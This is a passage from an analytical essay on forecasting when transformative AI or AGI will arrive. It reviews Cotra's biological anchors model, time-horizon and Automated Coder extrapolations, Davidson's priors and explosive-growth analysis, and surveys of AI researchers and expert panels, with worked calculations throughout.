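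Forecasts of the price of computing depend on the knowledge of people who study hardware. Cotra assumed that the price would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. She expected spending on training a network to rise rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based this cap on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Researchers learn little from training large networks about how much a country or company will pay for one.

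Together, these assumptions gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance for the earliest dates, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated it for late ones, because researchers might find routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

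### What critics disputed, and what went wrong

Some of the model's reviewers disagreed with it significantly, but Karnofsky did not think any of their objections showed that it contradicted a clear expert consensus. That is a weak test, since there was no consensus on most of the inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs that were uncertain and could change over time, such as the rate at which computing gets cheaper. He also expected faster algorithmic progress, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. A pseudonymous blogger, Nostalgebraist, argued that despite its complexity the model depended on one or two numbers, chiefly the continuing fall in the price of computing.

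Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method itself. By Alexander's account, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Similarly, nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but people could by 1920. Earlier forecasters had also based their estimates on the brain and been wrong. According to Alexander's earlier essay, *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky thought that one of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, erred by ignoring training. If researchers find a new approach, the cost of training a brain-sized network with 2020's methods is a poor guide to when AI will arrive.

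Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the model as a way to set limits on the date of transformative AI. A reader who replied to Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* compared her framework to a climate model, because people who disagree with an input can replace it. Someone who thinks data is the real obstacle, for example, can raise the training requirement and slow its decline, although this flexibility doesn't make the original inputs correct.

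In Alexander's judgement, the new approach Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026, and most of Cotra's framework had held up. AI had improved largely because developers used more computation, and she had been close on spending and prices. But Yudkowsky was apparently right that her dates were too late. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which made training about three times as efficient each year, rather than the 1.3 times she had assumed. Researchers later learned that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

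A simplified calculation shows how much that one input matters. GPT-3 took 10²³ FLOP and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, a gap of about 11.5 powers of ten. Alexander puts the growth that Cotra expected in "effective" computation, which counts both more computing and better algorithms, at 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap takes 11.5 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or about 21 years. Replacing 1.3 with 3 for algorithmic progress raises the annual growth to 8.3-fold and shortens the wait to 12.5 years. With all of Epoch AI's figures, growth is 10.7-fold and the wait is about 11 years, which would end in 2031. (Cotra's published median was later than even the slowest of these because she expected growth to slow down.)

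The most damaging mistake was in a machine-learning input, which Cotra had said was the part she had studied least. Expertise in machine learning might not have prevented it, because the best published measurement was about image recognition. The skill she most needed was noticing early which input the answer depended on. The mistake also weakens Karnofsky's defence. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026, so the model was a poor guide to the early limit as well.

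Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, and Alexander guessed in 2026 that it had since become earlier. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI on AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures and got 2030. Alexander observes that this matches current opinion, which may also be wrong.

### Extrapolating what AI systems can do

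Cotra had to guess how much computation a system that nobody had built would need. Many forecasters now start from what existing systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extend the trend to whatever length seems sufficient for transformative AI.

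The forecast depends heavily on that length. Suppose the horizon is now eight hours and doubles every four months. It would reach a 40-hour working week in about nine months and three months of work, or 480 hours, in about two years. METR's measurements can't show which length would be enough for AI to take over a programmer's job, since real jobs are messier than test tasks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, based part of its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* on such an extrapolation. The scenario's timelines model estimated when AI would surpass the best human programmers. Eli Lifland, who co-developed the model, gave a 45% chance that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially even if AI did not speed up AI research.

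If one doubling on such a curve takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … months. This sum never exceeds 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60, so the horizon becomes infinite within five years. The starting horizon doesn't affect the result, so a system that can do one-minute tasks reaches an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can do ten-hour tasks, provided both begin with the same doubling time.

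In 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal published a long critique of the model, objecting that too little evidence or theory supported its faster-than-exponential curve. Lifland gave reasons to think such growth was plausible. He also defended publishing the "least bad" model available, because it shows where the estimates come from and gives critics something to improve. That is a good reason to publish a model, but it gives little support to the model's dates. Lifland didn't fully believe them either. The model's median was December 2028, while his own was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he hadn't found. By 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

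The group has since rebuilt the model to forecast when the "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The group uses three measures to estimate how much effective computation such a system needs, then projects when a company will have that much.

| Measure | Where the data come from | What the forecaster has to judge |
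|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's tests of AI systems and timings of skilled people | What horizon an Automated Coder would have, if any finite one is enough, and whether growth accelerates |
| Coding speed-up | Surveys of AI company staff and experiments with programmers | The true speed-up today, its growth rate, and the level an Automated Coder would reach |
| Revenue | Sales of the leading AI developer, compared with an index of AI capabilities | The revenue that would go with an Automated Coder, and whether the past relation will hold |

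The modellers give coding speed-up the most weight, partly because they find it easier to say what level an Automated Coder would reach. In the simple version, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in 2026 were a twofold speed-up, a five-month doubling time and a twentyfold threshold for an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

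The evidence for the twofold figure is weak. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average estimate was fourfold, but employees of an AI company may overrate its product. The same calculation gives 13 months if the true figure is fourfold and 44 months if it is 1.04. The survey data also suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which Kokotajlo lengthened to five partly because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower.

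The group found that the leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many of its chips a company uses to serve customers, and the modellers expect growth to slow. An economist may be able to judge this better than a machine-learning researcher.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the uncertain inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. They also compare events with *AI 2027*, and events have so far moved somewhat more slowly than the scenario described. Brendan Halstead, another modeller,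 got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 when he ran the model with his own inputs. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

A forecaster who correctly dated the Automated Coder would still have to date the group's next major milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. To reach it, AI would also need skill in choosing which experiments to run, which the group calls research taste. Few measurements of that skill exist, and AI research may have bottlenecks that a simplified model misses. Halstead allowed for such bottlenecks by adding his own rule that, in a quarter of his simulations, the step between the two milestones had to take at least six months.

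## Estimates from probability, economics and the history of technology

The models described so far start from how AI works, what it costs to train or what it can already do. A forecaster can instead start from how long ambitious research usually takes or how fast economies have grown. This requires no knowledge of neural networks, but the forecaster has to decide which past cases AI resembles, and no discipline has a settled way of doing that.

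### A forecast from failure alone

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual starting date for AI research. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI, which Davidson defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. The answer is a "prior", a probability to hold before looking at more detailed evidence.

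The calculation starts from a rule by the French mathematician Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. This is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure before the real observations begin. After n real failures and no real successes, the total is one success in n + 2 observations, so the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

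With one trial a year from 1956 to 2020, n is 64 and the chance of AGI in the following year is 1/66. The chance of failure in all of the next 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this was far too high. By the same rule, a forecaster in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The rule is also sensitive to trivial choices. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

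His solution was to add more imaginary failures. Suppose that, before any research began, the first year had a chance p of success. This is like having seen one success in 1/p imaginary observations. After n real failures, the next trial succeeds with probability

1/(1/p + n).

By the same cancellation as before, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(1/p + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which p = 1/2. Davidson preferred p = 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within the first century of research. After 64 years without success, this value gives a chance of AGI in the next 16 years, by 2036, of 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

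The 64 years of failure make little difference. Without them, the chance of success in a 16-year period would be 16/315, or 5.1%. Someone who starts at 1/300 already expects decades of failure, so they learn little when it happens. In Davidson's framework, the failure to build AGI since the 1950s can't justify a probability much below 5%, though people sometimes cite it as a reason AGI can't be near. Anyone who gives a much lower probability must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

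Starting the count earlier doesn't change the estimate much either, if early years get less weight because technology advanced very slowly for most of them. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 amounted to only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate was about 3%. Counting every year equally since 5000 BC, when people arguably began trying to automate their work, would add almost 7,000 years of failure and cut the estimate to 0.22%.

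If AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, and the chance of making both within a century is still 25%, the estimate for 2036 rises to 5.4%. Two breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in the first few years, so more of the 25% falls in later decades. The calculation doesn't determine how many of the breakthroughs researchers had already made by 2020, so a sceptic who thinks that several remain has to argue this from knowledge of AI.

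### Choosing what AI resembles

The result depends mostly on p. To choose it, Davidson compared AGI with four other groups of cases, known as reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested chance in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | More than 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | Most informative |
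| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten candidates, few of which are likely to succeed within a decade | Less than 1/100, perhaps less than 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases in history | Less than 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | A study by AI Impacts of how long they stayed unsolved | About 1/170 | Least informative |

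The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. The class that Davidson found most relevant includes only successes, so it leaves out the fields that failed. He tried to allow for this in his more conservative estimate. He called all four arguments fairly weak, and thought that people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction.

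Tripling p to 1/100 gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036, and cutting it to a third, 1/900, gives 1.6%. Two careful people can therefore differ more than fivefold while agreeing on all the facts about AI. An expert in probability can show what is wrong with Laplace's version, but choosing between 1/100 and 1/900 requires knowledge of how past research projects have gone. Even a historian of technology would have few cases to work with. Davidson suggested testing the method by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, applying the method to each and checking whether its probabilities were well calibrated. He left this for future research.

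### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

A calendar year may be the wrong unit for a trial, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far as one trial. Judging by published papers, he estimated that this total grew by 11% a year for AI, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. A year of AI research therefore contains about 10.5 trials, roughly two and a half times the 4.2 in a year of American research as a whole.

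That makes 159 ordinary years of failure by 2020 and about 40 more trials by 2036. If p is still 1/300 for an ordinary year, the formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 39) = 40/498, or 8%. This is almost exactly double the estimate based on calendar years.

Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a trial. To set the chance per trial, he assumed that about five doublings of computation equal one doubling of researcher-years. He based this ratio on the same AlexNet measurement that Cotra used for algorithmic progress. His estimate for 2036 was 7% if developers spend up to $100 million on a training run by then, and 13% if they spend $100 billion.

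He raised his central figure to 15% after adding versions based on the computation done by brains and by evolution. Some of these assume that AGI was impossible until a training run used 10²¹ FLOP, about what a brain does in two weeks. Under that assumption, almost all of the failures since 1956 do not count as evidence.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
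|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine the methods, Davidson gave each an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had given AGI by 2020 a higher probability, since it had not arrived by then. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs that he found plausible, the probability for 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%.

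He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI was still absent at the end of 2025. The method leaves out how much more capable AI systems became between 2021 and 2025, because the person in isolation would learn only that five more years had passed without AGI.

They would, however, hear about the computation, which grew much faster than Davidson's cautious scenario allowed. That scenario limits spending to $100 million per run and assumes that the price of computing falls a hundredfold, so the largest run of 2036 would use about 2,200 times as much computation as GPT-3. If the largest runs of 2026 use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as recent growth rates suggest, they already use about 1,300 times as much computation as GPT-3, by Davidson's figures. So even this forecast, which is meant to require no knowledge of the technology, depended on a guess about the AI industry.

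One of the academics who reviewed the report objected to giving a single probability. A 50% chance of heads can describe a coin known to be fair or a coin we know nothing about, and a decision-maker may want to treat the two differently. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to five forecasts, four that AGI is far away and one that it is near. Paying for safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while keeping the money is worth 1 in both cases. The research is worth 3/5 on average, so a funder who goes by the average should keep the money. But a funder who wants to limit their worst possible regret would pay, because they could lose 2 by not paying and only 1 by paying. Someone who decides this way needs to see all five forecasts, because the average doesn't show how much they disagree.

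### Extrapolating the growth of the world economy

Economists can approach transformative AI through its effects. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether it could grow ten times as fast and double every two or three years. His full study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), defines "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year. This is close to the threshold used by Cotra, who defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. If economists could rule out such growth this century, they would also rule out transformative AI in her sense.

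The historical data support two opposite forecasts. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and extending that trend to 2100 gives no explosive growth. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth has sped up. The growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continues, the rate will reach 30% within decades.

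David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In this model, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at a finite date, like the faster-than-exponential curve in the *AI 2027* timelines model. Davidson reports that Roodman's model puts the first year of explosive growth at 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky notes that Roodman's study had no outside review, although much of its analysis reappears in Davidson's, which economists did review.

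Nobody expects infinite output, and Davidson thinks a model can still be useful before it reaches physical limits. He distrusts the extrapolation because the mechanism behind it stopped working around 1880. Before then, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop produces accelerating growth because everyone can use the same idea at once. If an economy doubles its workers and factories, it can double its output. If it also doubles its level of technology, each factory becomes more productive and output more than doubles.

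Then, as people in developed countries grew richer, they started having fewer children. More output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. The theory predicts this change, but the change also means that a curve fitted mostly to earlier centuries provides little evidence about the next one.

AI could restore the loop if it can do the work of people, because an economy can build more AI systems whenever it has the output to pay for them. In the simplest case, machines do everything and output is A × K, where K is the number of machines and A is what each produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output in new machines, it grows at a rate of s × A a year, ignoring wear and tear. Better technology raises A, so the growth rate keeps rising as technology improves. This doesn't happen if machines need people to operate them and the number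 of workers is fixed, because extra laptops are useless once every worker has one.

Without AI that can replace workers, similar models predict that growth will slow. Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to theories in which recent growth depended on an ever larger number of researchers. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so these theories imply that incomes will grow more slowly too. The same economics can therefore support a forecast of explosive growth or of stagnation, depending on whether AI can replace workers, and economists have no special knowledge of whether it can.

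### Did growth accelerate or jump?

If growth accelerated smoothly over the distant past, forecasters can extend the trend. But most research on very long-run growth describes a single jump around the industrial revolution, and forecasters can't tell from one jump when another might come.

The evidence that growth accelerated smoothly is mixed, and the ancient data are poor. As evidence for it, Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by level of technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. We would expect this if more people have more ideas, and an exact match had only a 1 in 120 chance of arising by luck. But growth around the industrial revolution was faster than Roodman's own model predicted. Davidson concludes that the feedback between people and ideas probably mattered a lot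 but doesn't fully explain the history of growth. He adds that anyone who believes growth comes in jumps and also rules out explosive growth should explain why there won't be another jump.

Two of the economists who reviewed his study gave explosive growth a much lower probability than he did. One of them accepted that growth had increased dramatically but objected to describing the increase as tenfold. If growth was 0.03% for most of history, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The record reliably shows an increase of about three percentage points, and growth of 30% would require another 27. After 25 years of 30% growth, people would be about 700 times richer, while the average American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation.

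The reviewer is right that the ratio is fragile, but Davidson points out that ruling out unprecedented growth rates would have been a mistake in the past. World output grew by about 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900, both higher than any earlier rate. The long record shows that 30% growth is not absurd, but it gives little reason to think such growth is likely.

### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

The economists' most important objection is that tasks AI can't do could limit growth. In a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which Davidson discusses, a single essential task that can't be automated is enough to prevent explosive growth.

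Suppose a product takes ten hours of human work and AI takes over nine of them. The same workers can then make ten times as much, but no more, however much the AI improves at its share of the work. An economy growing 30% a year would reach that tenfold limit in about nine years. If AI took over 99% of the work, the limit would be a hundredfold, and the economy would reach it in under 18 years. Even with a bottleneck, then, an economy could grow this fast for a decade or two, which many people would call transformative.

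Past automation suggests that bottlenecks matter well before that point. The reviewer who objected to the ratio cited an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Farming fell from about half of American output to a few per cent because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up overall economic growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't shorten trips across town and might make traffic worse.

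Davidson replies that AI might eventually automate every essential task, or that firms might reorganise their work to avoid the tasks it can't do. Either could happen, and past technologies are an imperfect guide because none of them could do research. But research has its own bottlenecks. For example, an AI scientist might need a larger particle accelerator to be built before it could test a theory.

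Even AI that can do every task has to be adopted before it raises productivity. For productivity to double every two or three years, businesses would have to replace their equipment just as quickly. Owners of the old equipment and workers trained to use it have good reasons to resist. Most people live in countries where consumption is at most a fifth of the level in the richest countries, even though the technology that made the richest countries rich already exists. If AI capable of replacing most workers arrived in 2040 and raised productivity as slowly as electricity did in American factories, its full effect would appear between 2060 and 2080.

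AI could spread faster than electricity did. An AI doctor or lawyer needs little new equipment, because people can consult it on phones they already own. AI that can do virtually any job could also do some of the work of installing itself, whereas someone had to rewire each factory for electricity. Davidson adds that governments and companies would have huge incentives to remove obstacles, and that one country could be enough to start explosive growth. He also notes that some businesses already grow by 30% a year and that large economies have managed 10% while catching up with richer ones. He puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half, but says he spent very little time on the question.

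The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such an acceleration in economic data and did not find them. Davidson accepts this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040, but thinks it is weak evidence about later decades.

### Why the disciplines disagree

These forecasts differ largely because each uses a different period as its baseline. The baseline for Davidson's prior begins in 1956. Economists who expect steady growth mostly look at the period since 1900, while Roodman started in 10,000 BC. Historians who expect slow adoption look at the decades after an invention. Each choice is reasonable because it suits a different part of the problem.

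Karnofsky used the prior and the growth studies to decide how much proof an early date needs, not as his main evidence about dates. They show that neither the failures since 1956 nor a century of steady growth is enough to dismiss transformative AI this century. Growth economists can also say what would follow if AI replaced workers, and which remaining tasks would hold the economy back. The history of technology is most informative about the delay between an invention and its effects. But Davidson says that forecasting growth as far ahead as 2100 is not a major specialism even within economics, so an economics professorship is limited evidence of skill at it.

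A forecast of explosive growth therefore depends most on the chance of human-level AI, which growth economics cannot supply. Davidson gives a more than one-in-three chance that AI able to replace human workers would lead to explosive growth. For the chance of human-level AI by 2080, he cites about 15% from his own prior and about 70% from Cotra's model. If we take one in three as the chance that explosive growth follows, the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2080 and leads to explosive growth is 5% using his prior and 23% using Cotra's model.

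## Surveys of AI researchers and economists

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about when they expect human-level AI. It emails researchers who have recently published at leading venues, so they qualify by having a paper accepted. The first two surveys covered two venues and the later two covered six, which helped raise the number of respondents from 738 in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023.

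AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%, down from about 15% in 2023. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

| Round | 50% year for HLMI | Years away | 50% year for full automation of labour | Gap in years |
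|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

With a 10% response rate, if half of the respondents expect HLMI before 2042, they make up only 5% of everyone invited. The share of all invitees who expect it by then could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. The extremes are unrealistic, but the survey would overstate the share if people who expect HLMI early are more likely to reply.

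This problem is visible in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), for which Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take a survey in 2012 and 2013.

| Group | Replies | Median 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 |
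| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 |

Members of the AGI group were committed to pursuing general AI and knew the two organisers from the conferences. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Their median date was 2040, the same as the survey's overall median, while every other group's median was 2048 or later.

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to rate their own expertise from 0 to 9. The average was 6.3 for technical work in AI and 5.9 for the questions about the future. Respondents rated themselves almost as expert at forecasting as at technical work, despite the lack of feedback on long-range forecasts.

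### How stable the answers are

The large gap between HLMI and full automation is the best-known reason to doubt that researchers have settled views on either. The two forecast dates also haven't moved together. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved two years earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. A year later, HLMI had moved another 12 years earlier and full automation 48 years earlier. These differences don't show that individuals contradicted themselves, because each round has a different sample, and Karnofsky noted of the survey he relied on that only a minority of respondents saw the wording that produced the much later dates. But two random groups from the same profession should give compatible answers if the profession has a considered view.

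Forecasts also depend on whether the question specifies a probability or a year. AI Impacts gives some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year by which HLMI will be that likely. It gives others a year and asks for the probability. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047 should give consistent answers to both questions, but respondents given a year tend to give lower probabilities, which imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues list framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

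Asking people for a number can make a subject look more prominent in their minds than it is. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Portfolio contrasts this with a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can take a risk seriously and still worry more about other things. Grace and colleagues, who ran the AI Impacts survey, stress that very few of their respondents have thought at length about AI's long-term effects.

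Surveys show little sign that senior AI researchers agree with one another about timelines or differ from their juniors, as might be expected if experience improved their judgment. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited authors were older and more eminent than the members of the Greek association, but the two groups had the same median forecast. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, but researchers from Asia expected it much sooner than those from North America. There is no obvious reason why a researcher's region should affect how well they read the evidence, so respondents seem to have been partly repeating the expectations of the people around them.

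The HLMI date has also moved closer in every round. Forecasters who have taken all the evidence into account can't predict which way they will next revise their forecasts, so a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they keep underreacting to new evidence. But there have been only three revisions, and if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction one time in four. The change in venues after 2022 also makes the rounds harder to compare.

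### Whether builders see further

Karnofsky had a more basic objection to relying only on AI researchers. He compared it to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. Such companies understand some of what matters, but in his view developing a technology is a different activity from forecasting its course. The comparison also suggests a conflict of interest, because both kinds of company benefit from particular beliefs about the future.

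He still used the surveys. The first row of his summary of the evidence was an expert survey that implied about a 20% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, and he took comfort that his own probabilities were similar. If the respondents hadn't thought much about the subject, their agreement shouldn't have comforted him much, though it does show that he wasn't contradicting them.

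One argument for surveying AI researchers is that they see progress first. Sarma and colleagues consider experts' direct knowledge of technical progress and the remaining difficulties to be the main strength of expert surveys. Someone who has watched a method fail for years, or has just seen it start to work, has evidence that outsiders get late or never.

The reply is probably right about a small number of researchers, but these surveys are a poor way to reach them. Frontier companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from, so AI Impacts thinks their staff are probably underrepresented. The typical respondent may learn about the best systems when everyone else does. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the forecast date for HLMI then moved 12 years closer. If most respondents had seen that progress coming, we would expect the date to have moved less.

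Seeing progress early also helps most with forecasts of the next year or two, and much less with forecasts that depend on regulation or adoption.

### A panel of four professions

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to ask a fixed group of people for forecasts every month. Most of the questions concern measurable outcomes, so the institute can later score the answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first three waves, with 339 experts, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They sought prominent people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, so they selected for reputation rather than forecasting skill.

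| Group | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions; the rest mostly early-career researchers or in research posts without tenure |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors; 30 of the 68 come from top-50 institutions |
| AI policy | 119 | Staff of organisations such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI |
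| Superforecasters | 60 | Chosen for accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments |
| General public | about 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in earlier research, reweighted to match the American population |

LEAP partly addresses the complaint that experts answer such questions without much thought. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations for their forecasts that averaged 92 words. Nearly half of the superforecasters' explanations were over 100 words long, compared with a quarter of the experts'.

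Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on most questions. The institute compared every pair of groups on every question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The institute found no systematic differences between the groups, so the results don't support the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI while people in the industry are optimistic.

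The institute describes the share of significant results, 32 out of 408 comparisons (7.8%), as similar to what chance would produce. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess may still be due to chance because the comparisons aren't independent: each group appears in three of the six pairings on every question, and the same people answer many questions. If the comparisons were independent, 32 would be hard to explain by chance.

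LEAP could also have missed a modest gap between the professions, though it is less likely to have missed a large one. If two groups of 76 people each forecast a percentage, and individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 20 × √(2/76), or about 3.2 points. The difference must then exceed about 6.4 points to be statistically significant, and the groups would need to differ by about 9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

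Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of forecasts, while the public was indistinguishable from experts on only 9%. The public differed more often partly because it generally expected less progress, and partly because small differences are easier to detect with 1,400 members of the public than with 60 superforecasters. Where superforecasters and experts differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The median expert thought autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster thought they would provide 8%. The exception was drug discovery, where superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

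Individuals disagreed far more than professions did. A quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave a chance below 30%. Murphy and colleagues divided the total variation in forecasts into the uncertainty that each person expressed, which accounted for 49%, and the disagreement between people, which accounted for 51%.

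In an invented example, one expert thinks AI will assist with 10% of work hours in some future year and another thinks 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 10² = 100. Each forecast is 10 points from their average, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 points. A minister who relied on one expert's stated uncertainty would therefore work with a range about 30% too narrow. LEAP's variance also splits nearly evenly, so the same would apply to a minister who consulted a single panellist, and choosing that panellist by profession would hardly help.

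### When the panel expects AGI

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that the person does.
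- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote gives a less precise but more demanding version of the definition, which requires outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". A system could outperform 90% of professionals without outperforming the best one, so people who had the footnote's version in mind might well give later dates.

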